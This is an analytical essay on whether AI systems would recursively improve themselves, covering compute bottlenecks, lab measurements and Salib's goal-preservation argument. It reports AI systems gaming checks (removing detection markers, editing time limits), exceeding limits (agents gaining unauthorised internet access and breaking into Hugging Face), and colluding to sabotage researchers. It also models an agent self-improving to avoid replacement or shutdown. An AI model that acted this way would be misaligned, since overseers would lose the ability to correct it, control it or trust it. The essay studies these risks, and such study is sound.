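The estimate of σ, which measures how easily a company can replace researchers with computing power, relies on computing power having become much cheaper relative to researchers. If a company can easily replace one with the other, it should now use far more computing power per employee. If wages double relative to the price of computing and computing power per employee also doubles, σ is 1. If computing power per employee instead rises sixfold, σ is about 2.6.

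The first model counts all the computing power a company uses for research, and gives a σ of 2.58. The second counts how many experiments the company could run at the size of its largest models (its research computing power divided by its training computing power), and gives a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra thinking would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

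The two models disagree because AI systems grew faster than computing got cheaper. Suppose, hypothetically, that the price of computing falls to a tenth while the largest AI systems come to need 100 times as much computing power. A full-size experiment then costs ten times as much. If the company buys 100 times as much computing power for research, under the first model it has switched to an input that has become cheap. Under the second, it is running the same number of experiments as before even though each costs ten times as much, which suggests that it can't do without them.

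Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the models. The first rests on better data. But if it were correct, the answer should stay the same after allowing for the size of the largest AI models, and instead it changes completely.

The data are too weak to settle the matter. Companies rarely publish how much computing power they use for research, so the economists assumed it was always a third of what companies used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changes in their data, and they acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also uncertain. It stays well above 1 when they include only DeepMind, whose wage data are the best, but a different way of pricing computing lowers it to 0.89, below the threshold.

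### Ways round a shortage of experiments

If researchers can predict a full-size result from an experiment a thousandth as large, the same chips allow a thousand times as many experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that developers already extrapolate from very small models, and that further research could improve these predictions. But some improvements behave differently at different sizes, as Gundlach and colleagues found when they compared the Transformer with the LSTM. Whitfill and Wu add that a fixed gain from smaller experiments doesn't change the condition for acceleration. It multiplies the number of experiments once, and after that the shortage of computing power returns. To avoid the shortage permanently, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

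More efficient training reduces the computing power each experiment needs, but it also makes the next model more powerful for the same computing power. If researchers have to test their ideas on models as advanced as the one they plan to train, the two effects cancel out. An agent that only wants to reach a given level of capability with fewer chips doesn't have this problem, because experiments at that level do need less computing power.

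As its software gets more efficient, an AI system can also do the same thinking on fewer chips and use the rest to run experiments. This helps at first, but if half the chips already run experiments, the system can at most double the number used for experiments.

Better thinking can also reduce the number of experiments needed, because a good researcher avoids tests that are unlikely to be informative and designs the others carefully. Some progress needs no large training run. Davidson and colleagues cite estimates by Epoch AI that certain improvements made after training, such as better ways of using a finished model, were each equivalent to a 5- to 30-fold increase in effective compute. Developers can test some of them within a day, whereas training a leading model takes about three months. Once such improvements run out, the system has to train a new model.

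Training data could also run short. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites a forecast that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can make their own data by attempting problems and learning from the attempts that pass an automatic check. AI research is fairly similar, because a program can measure whether a change made training faster. In biology, the answers may have to come from slow experiments. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) notes that even an AI that designed a perfect drug in seconds would have to wait years for clinical trials. So an AI might improve quickly at AI research but much more slowly at the work it ultimately wants to do, which would give it less reason to keep improving.

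Recent progress at Anthropic is only a partial test of these arguments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns how far AI has sped up the company's research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the findings as progress at about twice the earlier rate, with no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, and the company's computing power was far from fixed. Tadepalli argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more computing power too. Allowing for this reduces the share of the acceleration due to AI itself from METR's estimate of 80 per cent to less than half.

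### What AI researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and non-profits. Computing power came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews, and data in five. Some researchers saw the shortage of computing power as an engineering problem that more investment would solve, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth.

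In 16 of the interviews, the researcher raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Only two clearly rejected the idea of recursive self-improvement. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers had seen first-hand how earlier objections failed, but sceptics pointed out that the companies depend on investors and have reason to exaggerate.

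Fifteen of the researchers distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can easily produce many ideas. If they are right, experiments matter even more, because testing is the surest way to tell them apart.

The interviews are better evidence of the range of arguments than of how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, didn't choose them at random, and finished before the rapid progress of 2026.

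In ten interviews, researchers also said that when computing power is scarce, companies must choose between using it to serve customers and using it to speed up their own research. One researcher thought $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of AI researchers' salaries, in which case a company would do much better to keep its best model for its own research.

### Software, chip design and chip factories

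A self-improving AI could eventually get more or better chips. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops. In the first, AI improves only software. In the second, it designs better chips and machines for making them. In the third, AI and robots build more chip factories, doing everything from mining the raw materials to running the finished plants. The researchers describe their figures as very rough.

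| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room to grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model: about 3 months | 50% | 1 trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | Refitting factories and printing new chips: many months | 65% | 1 million-fold |
| Chip production | Building new factories: years | 80% | 100,000-fold on Earth |

The slower loops are more likely to accelerate, partly because the returns ratio for chips has been very high. The production loop hardly needs new ideas, since twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, as long as raw materials don't run short. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at 75 per cent for the first two loops together and 90 per cent for all three, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation and war.

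They expect the loops to start in the order of the table, because software is entirely digital and AI companies know their own work best. This could lead to what they call a "bumpy" scenario, in which software improves rapidly by a factor of about a thousand and then slows down for lack of better chips. Progress would resume once AI had redesigned the chips or built new factories, but much more slowly at first because these loops take longer. New chips would also restart the software loop, because they could run algorithms that the old ones couldn't.

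An agent's drive to improve itself could fall and rise again in the same way. Suppose it has ten years left and its software has almost stopped improving, so it starts working on its goal instead. It could use a fifth of its resources for three years to build factories that would then double its output. Building them would take 0.6 years' worth of work and add seven years' worth. The project would be worthwhile with more than 3.6 years left, even though further software improvements would not be. An agent with three years left would not build the factories, because they would open too late to help.

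Companies are already spending heavily to get round the limits of their present chips. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for Epoch AI, that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. Growth at these rates has to slow unless chip production speeds up. Davidson and colleagues noted in 2025 that Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about every year. If one buyer's spending quadruples each year while total sales double, its share of the market doubles each year. A company that starts with a tenth of the market would need all of it in a little over three years, and could then expand only as fast as chip production.

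### How far away are the physical limits?

Conventional computing erases information, and physics sets a minimum for the energy this takes. Under a principle that Rolf Landauer published in 1961, erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. Davidson and colleagues estimate that chips could improve about a millionfold before they approach this limit, though only about a hundredfold with present technology. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might go further.

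The limit for software is much less certain. The researchers assume that the first AI as capable as the best human experts will take about 10<sup>29</sup> operations to train, and estimate that a human brain does about 10<sup>24</sup> while it learns. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore be a 100,000-fold gain. They guess that a further ten-millionfold gain might be possible.

Production depends on energy. Energy captured on Earth could power perhaps 100,000 times as much computing hardware as the world ran in 2025. Together, the three loops could multiply effective compute by about 10<sup>23</sup>.

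How soon an agent would reach that ceiling depends on its growth rate. It would take 23 years at the recent rate of about tenfold a year, a little over two years at ten times that speed, and 76 days at a doubling every day, which Davidson and colleagues consider conceivable as a theoretical maximum. Chips alone would take much longer at their recent pace. If computing per dollar keeps improving by a factor of 1.5 a year, a millionfold gain would take 34 years. For each growth rate, these times are more likely too short than too long, because progress would probably slow well before any of these limits.

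An agent with a near deadline would stop improving itself before it reached the ceiling. Suppose self-improvement multiplies its effective compute by ten each year, and its output grows in proportion. With ten years left, it should improve itself until about five months before the deadline, by which time its compute will have grown less than 10<sup>10</sup>-fold. If it had a thousand years, it would reach the ceiling of 10<sup>23</sup> after 23 years and should spend the other 977 working. Its drive to improve itself would then level off unless it could get more energy from space. Capturing the Sun's entire output would allow roughly another billionfold increase.

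## What happens when today's AI systems work on improving AI?

AI systems already do some of the work of improving AI, so researchers can measure the results directly instead of inferring them from human research. But producing a better system doesn't prove that self-improvement compounds. *From Grind to Grasp* proposes a test with two parts. First, the old system must have helped produce the new one, meaning that a change to the old system would have changed the outcome. Second, the new system must be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources.

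Suppose a coding agent uses 100 hours of computing to raise its score on a hard test from 40 to 50. If its successor can get from 50 to 60 in 80 hours, and the two steps are equally valuable, the gain is recursive. If the successor needs 150 hours, the agent has become better at coding but not at improving itself. It doesn't matter how quickly the successor could repeat the step from 40 to 50, because each improvement has to start from the system that makes it.

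With a fixed stock of chips, this test agrees with the condition that r must be above 1 if the improvement is a doubling of efficiency and the work is measured in computing. In the earlier example, with λ at 0.5 and β at 0.4, each doubling takes about 93 per cent as much chip time as the one before. But it takes about 87 per cent more hours of work by virtual researchers, because twice as many of them now run on the same chips. The test's result can therefore depend on how we measure the work.

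### Agents that rewrite themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues described in 2025, is a coding agent that edits its own program. The agent consists of a language model and the code that gives it instructions and tools. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions. That agent looks at its failures, rewrites its own code and takes SWE-bench, a test of software problems built from real bug reports. Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

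The researchers also ran a version in which the original agent made all the edits. Progress in that version leveled off sooner and at a lower score. This is good evidence for the first part of the test, because the improved agents evidently made better edits than the original would have. It is weaker evidence for the second part, because a higher final score doesn't show that later gains took less computing than earlier ones.

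The language model never changed, which probably limited the gains. When the researchers ran the best agent with a newer model, it scored almost 60 per cent without further edits. An agent that can rewrite only its instructions and tools eventually runs out of useful changes.

Other systems do change the model, by training it on material it has generated. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Song and colleagues had language models answer questions, grade their own answers and train on the best ones. Large and small models alike stopped improving after two or three rounds. A model can learn from its own grades only as long as it is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. Training narrows that gap and makes the answers less varied, so the model has fewer distinct answers to choose from in the next round.

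A related system from 2025, R-Zero, uses two copies of a model. One sets mathematics problems, and the other learns to solve them by treating its own most frequent answer to each problem as correct. Over three rounds, a small model's average score on mathematics tests rose from about 43 to 49 per cent, with most of the gain in the first round. The problems got harder each round, and the share of these answers that were actually correct fell from 79 to 63 per cent.

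Poor feedback can also steer improvement in the wrong direction. Zhang and colleagues asked their agent to stop making up results for tools it hadn't used. One version of the agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect the made-up results.

A curve can also flatten because scores are approaching the test's maximum. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark on reproducing research results. AI systems' success rate on it rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later, so their scores could hardly reflect any further improvement.

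These causes of flattening affect the drive to self-improve differently. An agent whose self-training has stalled because of unreliable grades may still have good reason to develop a better way of checking answers. If its language model is the limit, it may have to train a new one, which takes far more computing. If only the benchmark has reached its maximum, the agent's reasons to improve haven't changed, unless a high score on that benchmark was its goal.

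### Improving while customers wait

Self-improvement experiments usually don't require the agent to give up other work. *Serve Now or Improve Later?* includes this trade-off, but a scheduling program makes the decision instead of the agent. Wei and colleagues designed the program, LearnSched, to compare a tool's expected savings with the resources needed to build it, then choose when the agent should build the tool and when it should answer requests.

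Building tools was worthwhile when requests kept coming. With tools, the agent gave 171 correct answers on time out of 192 and used about 23,000 tokens. Without them, it gave 53 and used about 72,000 tokens. When requests were rare, building tools produced just one more correct answer on time out of eight and took 1,660 extra tokens. The agent and its methods were the same in both cases, but it had much less reason to improve when it had little work ahead.

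Many tools brought little or no benefit. Nine of LearnSched's attempts to build one did not save as many tokens as they used. In a separate experiment, the agent wrote guidance for itself to use on later programming tasks. On one serving system, it used the guidance on only 27 of the 53 tasks for which guidance was ready, and on another it used it on 38 of 89. An agent that assumed it would use each improvement whenever it could would therefore greatly overestimate the value of improving.

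How soon a tool saved as much as it took to build also depended heavily on whether the savings were counted in tokens or in the time graphics chips were active. One tool reached that point after two uses when counted in tokens, but five when counted in chip time. Another needed three uses when counted in tokens, but 80 when counted in chip time.

An agent may do better to postpone even a worthwhile improvement. In one simulated case, the agent could start building a tool during a short quiet period or wait 100 seconds for a longer one. Starting early meant saving unfinished work and restarting the service an extra time, which took 70 seconds. Waiting delayed the finished tool by only five seconds and saved far more computing than the delay lost. Wei and colleagues ran 1,920 such scenarios, comparing LearnSched with a simpler scheduler that also counted all the costs. LearnSched did better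 in 91, all of which involved slow restarts, and equally well in the rest. An agent's drive to improve itself can therefore drop to zero for a while and then return, even if its goal and the value of the improvement stay the same.

These tools helped the agent answer requests, but Wei and colleagues didn't test whether each tool made the next one easier to build. The results are evidence about when self-improvement is worthwhile, and they don't show recursive self-improvement.

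### AI systems as researchers

A research agent could make its successors easier to build by choosing better experiments, which matters most if computing power for experiments is what limits progress. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this skill in *TasteVal*, using eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each AI model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model, which separates skill at choosing experiments from skill at programming them.

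Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best attempt by 24 recruited experts on each task, measured by the experimental computing needed for the same progress. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

This trend comes closer to the second part of the recursion test than the self-training results, because newer models need fewer resources to make research progress. But every model faced the same tasks, whereas a self-improving model has to improve on itself, which may get harder as it gets better. *TasteVal* also doesn't measure how much each model contributed to building the next, so human researchers with more computing power could produce the same trend.

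AI agents have also done entire research projects. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic gave nine agents an AI safety problem in April 2026 and let them propose hypotheses, run experiments and share their findings. The agents closed 97 per cent of a performance gap, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers who worked for a week. The agents spent about 800 hours on the problem, probably around ten times as long as the humans, but the computing cost only $18,000, or about $22 an hour.

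In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that AI agents at Anthropic had reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small, openly available models. The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But the agents were improving other, weaker models, so this is evidence of research ability rather than self-improvement. The work would become part of a recursive process if the same methods were used to train the agents' successors and made them better researchers.

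Running more agents in parallel saves time but can use more tokens in total. *From Grind to Grasp* cites Toby Ord's estimates for a security benchmark, on which four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same score, and sixteen needed about four times as many. If all the agents work at the same speed, four finish in about half the time and sixteen in about a quarter. This matches a λ of 0.5, although finding security flaws may be easier or harder to divide among agents than AI research.

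### Measuring whole companies

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much research and development work AI does across 378 categories of tasks. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that the share AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

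That is a rapid change, but research hasn't necessarily sped up by the same amount. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The speed-up could be larger if AI also helped people with the other 74 per cent, or smaller if they had to spend time checking its work. The share also doesn't account for how many experiments the company had the computing power to run.

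Measures of code output have the same problem. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that the real productivity gain is unclear. Some of the extra code may be for programs that weren't worth writing before.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar situation inside that company. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher's coding agents used more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices outside customers pay. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since records began in January 2025, though the company's computing power had also grown considerably.

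The agents still depended on people. A person had to step in at least once on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of the agents' output. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up by less than these figures, because the tasks that agents can't do take up a growing share of researchers' time.

Asking employees how much AI helps them doesn't solve the problem. When Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey to assess the risks of automated research, METR (2026) objected that the sample was small and that such questions are hard to answer accurately. Even an accurate answer is hard to convert into an estimate of overall progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed, while Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic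 employees 4x more productive* argues that researchers working about five times as fast would be enough.

METR's later assessment of Anthropic avoids this conversion by measuring how fast the company's models improved. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. They found that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

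Other reasonable ways of analysing the index gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the benchmarks mostly consist of tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. METR is nevertheless confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

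METR tentatively attributes 80 per cent of the increase in the pace of progress to AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. Without AI, the pace would have been about 1.2, so AI made progress roughly 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

Companies may also choose how to present uncertain figures. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below 2, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated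 research, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

Whether these companies pass the recursion test depends on whether we count human work or computing. *From Grind to Grasp* recommends counting the two separately, because agents can take over human work while using much more computing. Suppose a laboratory can supply 10 hours of human work and 500 chip-hours a day, and can use both at the same time. The table gives invented figures for two successive improvements of equal value.

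| Improvement | Human work | Computing | Shortest possible time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 hours | 1,000 chip-hours | 10 days |
| Second | 40 hours | 3,000 chip-hours | 6 days |

The second improvement takes less time and less human work than the first, but three times as much computing. It passes the test when measured by human work but not when measured by computing. Human work is also no longer the bottleneck, so reducing it further wouldn't save more time.

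Anthropic may be in a similar position. Its models have been improving about twice as fast as before, but its spending on computing, which includes computing for customers, has grown about fourfold a year. Each improvement may therefore take less human effort but more computing than before. The published figures are good evidence that AI helps build its successors and that progress has sped up, but they don't show that each new system can make the next comparable gain with less total work.

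### Improvement that nobody ordered

In all these cases, people chose what to improve, supplied the computing power and decided when to stop. The results therefore measure how well AI systems can improve AI, but show very little about how much they would do so for their own reasons. The companies' research is driven mainly by the companies themselves. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI restricted work on its most advanced model for security reasons. The following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59 per cent, but about 85 per cent of the freed computing power went to work on other models.

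There is much less evidence of AI systems seeking improvement without instructions. The closest case is a July 2026 incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents were each supposed to complete a cybersecurity test in isolation. According to *From Grind to Grasp*, agents instead used shared files to pass findings and tasks to later runs, and some abandoned their own assignments to join collective projects. They also gained unauthorised internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

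Passing on findings fits a broad definition of self-improvement if the later agents count as successors with the same goals, because they started out knowing more than the earlier ones. The extra access was useful too. But in their accounts of the incident, neither *From Grind to Grasp* nor *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes agents changing their own models or training new ones. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task by accident, so they may have wanted only to pass the test.

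An earlier and even more modest example comes from 2024, when the company Sakana AI reported that its automated research system sometimes exceeded the time limit for an experiment. The system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment run faster. A longer limit gives the system more time for its current task but doesn't make it more capable.

The lack of stronger cases isn't good evidence that the drive is weak. Most agents work on one request for a few hours at most, which is too short for a major improvement to be worthwhile. The message boards partly changed this, because work that came too late to help one agent could still help the next. But the agents may have followed the notes simply because language models are trained to follow written instructions.

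An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same agent jobs of different lengths and letting it improve its tools first, without telling it whether to do so. If the agent prepared longer for longer jobs, and stopped preparing when the gains became too small, its behaviour would match the stopping rules. If it prepared for the same amount of time whatever the job, habits learned in training would be a better explanation.

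## Would an agent avoid self-improvement for fear of changing its goals?

An agent may have a reason not to improve itself even if it has plenty of work ahead and self-improvement offers good returns, because the improved version might have different goals. Omohundro thought some modifications would be disastrous by an agent's own standards, but he expected careful agents to improve themselves anyway. Salib thinks this danger would usually stop agents from improving themselves.

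Many people worry that an AI system more capable than its makers could disempower or kill them if its goals differed from theirs, and nobody yet has a reliable way to make the goals match. Salib points out that an AI system takes the same risk when it builds a more capable successor or turns itself into one. When he writes that AI systems would "fear" improvement, he means only that they would act as if they feared it.

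### How a successor could end up with other goals

In Salib's example, an AI that makes paperclips builds a more capable AI to collect steel for it. The second AI may then take apart the computers the first one runs on, because they contain steel. Giving both AIs the same goal may not help. If the first AI's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible itself, a second AI with a copy of that goal will also aim to make them itself, and the two will compete for the same metal. Salib expects such self-centred goals to be common, because training usually rewards a system only for its own actions.

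Two agents that both want paperclips, whoever makes them, have no such conflict. But the first AI may not want exactly what its training rewarded. A system can learn to value something that merely coincided with the reward in training, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In an experiment Salib describes, an AI earned rewards for opening chests and used up a key on each. Chests always outnumbered keys during training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers gave the AI twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, though half were useless.

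The paperclip maker might similarly have learned to value bending metal into paperclip shapes. If it trained a successor with the same rewards, the successor might discover that casting is faster and learn to value casting instead. The successor would make more paperclips, but by the first AI's standards it would be wasting metal.

An AI can't simply copy its real goal into a successor, because training has spread that goal over billions of parameters that nobody can fully interpret. Salib concludes that aligning a successor, or making sure it pursues its maker's goals, is about as hard for an AI as for people.

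### Which ability comes first

Salib argues that whether an agent would improve itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: to improve itself, to see the risk in doing so, and to align the improved version.

| First | Second | Third | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the risk | Improve | Align | Waits until it can align a successor |
| See the risk | Align | Improve | Improves as soon as it can |
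| Improve | See the risk | Align | Improves, stops when it sees the risk, and resumes once it can align |
| Improve | Align | See the risk | Improves without a pause |
| Align | Either | Either | Improves as soon as it can |

Salib considers the first row by far the most likely, because the abilities get harder in that order. Most people can understand the risk, only a few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. An agent could also build many kinds of more capable successors, and an aligned one is just one of them, so it would probably find ways to build the others first. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability for a time, "at least if AIs have their way". If alignment turned out to be easier than improving AI, the pause wouldn't happen, but people would probably solve alignment soon too.

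The order is less certain than this suggests. The short essay *AGI systems & humans will both need to solve the alignment problem* leaves open whether AI systems will recognize the problem as soon as they understand their own situation, or only after they have far surpassed people and noticed their goals drifting. Salib himself warns that a narrow system built only to improve AI might never recognize it.

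Salib first posted the paper in May 2023, when GPT-4 could already explain the risk. AI systems have since taken over much of the work of building their successors, and progress has sped up. This is some evidence that being able to explain the risk isn't enough to make a system resist. But people ordered the work, and these systems may have no lasting goals for a successor to threaten.

Salib also argues that AI systems could resist improvement together. They might show one another their code to prove that they would keep an agreement, and identical copies could predict one another's choices. Agreement would be easier at first because there would be only a few such systems. They might also hold back human researchers by corrupting the researchers' data or adding bugs to their code. But a single system that broke the agreement could build the successor the others were trying to prevent, and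 pressure from competitors might lead one to do so.

### How much risk is worth taking

Salib's agents wait until they have solved alignment, but an agent could also accept some risk of changing its goal if the expected gain were large enough. Suppose an improvement multiplies what the agent can achieve by m and preserves its goal with probability q. If a successor with a different goal is worth nothing to the agent, the improvement multiplies its expected achievement by qm, so it is worthwhile only if qm is greater than 1. For example, an improvement that lets the agent achieve 25 per cent more needs more than an 80 per cent chance of preserving the goal.

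In the table, the first step doubles what the agent can achieve, and each later step brings half the percentage gain of the one before. Every step has a 90 per cent chance of preserving the goal and uses no time or resources.

| Step | m | qm | Achievement if the goal survives | Chance it has survived | Expected achievement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.80 | 2.00 | 90% | 1.80 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.35 | 3.00 | 81% | 2.43 |
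| 3 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 3.75 | 73% | 2.73 |
| 4 | 1.125 | 1.01 | 4.22 | 66% | 2.77 |
| 5 | 1.0625 | 0.96 | 4.48 | 59% | 2.65 |

The agent should stop after the fourth step, even though the fifth would make it 6 per cent more capable without using any resources. It should stop after the seventh step if each step had a 99 per cent chance of preserving its goal, and after the first if the chance were 60 per cent.

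If the gains from self-improvement never shrink, the risk of losing its goal may never stop the agent. When the goal has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each step, any steady gain above about 11 per cent a step means that another step raises expected achievement. An agent that maximises expected achievement would then keep going, like the player in the coin game who never quits, and would almost certainly lose its goal eventually.

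The risk of goal change matters most to agents that have little left to gain. An agent with a 95 per cent chance of complete success can raise that chance by at most 5 percentage points, so a self-improvement is worthwhile only if the agent's goal has a better than 95 per cent chance of surviving it.

A changed successor may still be worth something to the agent. In the online discussion *Does the hardness of AI alignment undermine FOOM*, one participant argued that a successor's extra power may outweigh the risk if it keeps some of the agent's more important goals. If a changed successor were half as useful to the agent in the table as an unchanged one, the agent should take the fifth step too. But a successor can also be worse than useless, like Omohundro's book lover who starts burning books. If a changed successor did as much harm as an unchanged one would do good, the agent would gain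 nothing by going beyond the second step.

An agent can also try to improve its odds before it improves itself. In the example, raising q from 90 to 99 per cent would increase the best expected achievement from 2.77 to 4.38. An agent with 100 years left should therefore be willing to spend nearly 37 of them on alignment research if the increase required it. So the risk of goal change could delay an agent's work on its goal for decades, even while its capability isn't growing.

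The agent would also need a way to estimate q. *SAHOO* (2026) proposes a "Goal Drift Index" for systems that improve themselves in rounds. The index tracks changes in the meaning, wording, structure and statistical distribution of a system's outputs. In tests on three kinds of task, the paper's safeguards kept alignment stable while quality improved. But outputs are only indirect evidence of goals, and a system whose goals have changed may still produce similar outputs. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, adds that if a system revises the mechanism that selects its successors, earlier guarantees need checking again. How well goals survive a long series of such revisions is still an open question.

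### Improvements that seem safe

When Salib posted a shorter version of the paper on the Alignment Forum, several readers objected that an agent could become much more capable without redesigning its mind. It could install faster processors and more memory, add a calculator and a search engine, or train narrow systems as its "fingers". It could also run copies of itself that can't make further copies, and delete each one after its task, so that none lasts long enough for its goals to drift far.

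Salib agreed that some improvements carry less risk, but thought they were also less likely to transform an agent's abilities. He added that even running faster might change an agent's priorities, citing Bostrom's point that a human mind running at enormous speed would probably behave very differently from the original. Copies of an agent might compete if each wanted to do the job itself, and large groups often behave in ways that none of their members intended.

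The readers have the stronger argument about hardware. Davidson and colleagues estimated that chips could improve about a millionfold before they approached physical limits, so an agent that only bought better chips could still improve a great deal. If a hardware upgrade had a 99.9 per cent chance of preserving the agent's goal, it would be worthwhile for any gain above about 0.1 per cent, ignoring other drawbacks. The risk of goal change would then affect which improvements an agent chose more than whether it improved at all.

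Memory and tools look less safe. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work through a set of programming problems three times and write down strategies from its experience. The underlying language model never changed. The agent's refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4 per cent without these notes to 54.4 per cent with them, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. In other tests, agents followed whatever had earned good feedback, and a customer-service agent began to offer refunds nobody had asked for.

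These results show that notes can greatly change an agent's behaviour, but not that they change its final goal. The damage is also easy to undo by deleting the notes, since the model itself hasn't changed. Shao and colleagues found that every model they tested also became less safe after training on its own material, which does change the model.

Another reader suggested that an agent could change itself in small steps, check each one and restore a backup if something went wrong. Salib replied that once the goal had changed, the new version would want to keep its new goal and wouldn't restore the old one. Testing the change on a separate copy would avoid this problem, as long as the copy didn't hide what it wanted. Small steps don't reduce the risk by themselves, because ten steps that each have a 99 per cent chance of preserving the goal have only about a 90 per cent chance of preserving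 it together.

### Goals that are easier to pass on

The difficulty of aligning a successor depends partly on the goal. Human values are too complicated for people to state fully, but "as many paperclips as possible, whoever makes them" fits on one line. An agent whose program contained its goal in that form could copy the line and test whether the successor acted on it. Salib's argument applies mainly to systems that learn their goals in training, as today's do, because even a simple goal is hard to copy if nobody can find it in the trained system.

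An AI might also be better placed than people to find it. In the online discussion about FOOM, one participant noted that an AI could inspect itself closely, experiment on copies, and would be building something similar to itself. People trying to align AI have to put their values into a very different kind of mind. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an essay on the website If Anyone Builds It, suggests that a system produced by today's training methods might also work out how to build a much more comprehensible AI that understands itself. The first rebuilding would still be risky, but later steps might be much safer. In the formula, q would rise as the agent improved, so the agent might stop improving itself for a long time and then resume.

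### When staying the same is risky too

The argument so far assumes that the agent can always keep its present abilities and goal. But developers replace old models, as Salib notes, and people might shut an agent down. Suppose an agent expects a 60 per cent chance that its developers will replace it with a system that has unrelated goals, which it could prevent by improving itself. Staying the same is then worth only 0.4 times as much as it would be without that risk, so a step is worthwhile if qm is greater than 0.4. A step that doubled the agent's capability would be worthwhile even with only a 25 per cent chance of preserving its goal, since 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

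This applies only if improvement protects the agent from replacement. If the improved version is just as likely to be replaced, the threshold goes back to 1. Developers who noticed the improvement might even act sooner.

Developers may also improve the agent themselves, even if it is reluctant. Its reluctance would then slow progress only if it could refuse or sabotage the work. Developers could try to remove the reluctance by giving the agent a different kind of goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to convert a goal into one that makes an agent accept updates to its goal. The paper proves that the agent performs as well as before when nobody requests an update, and that the method can be extended to any successors the agent creates. Such an agent would have no reason to resist retraining just because its goal might change.

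### Small errors that grow

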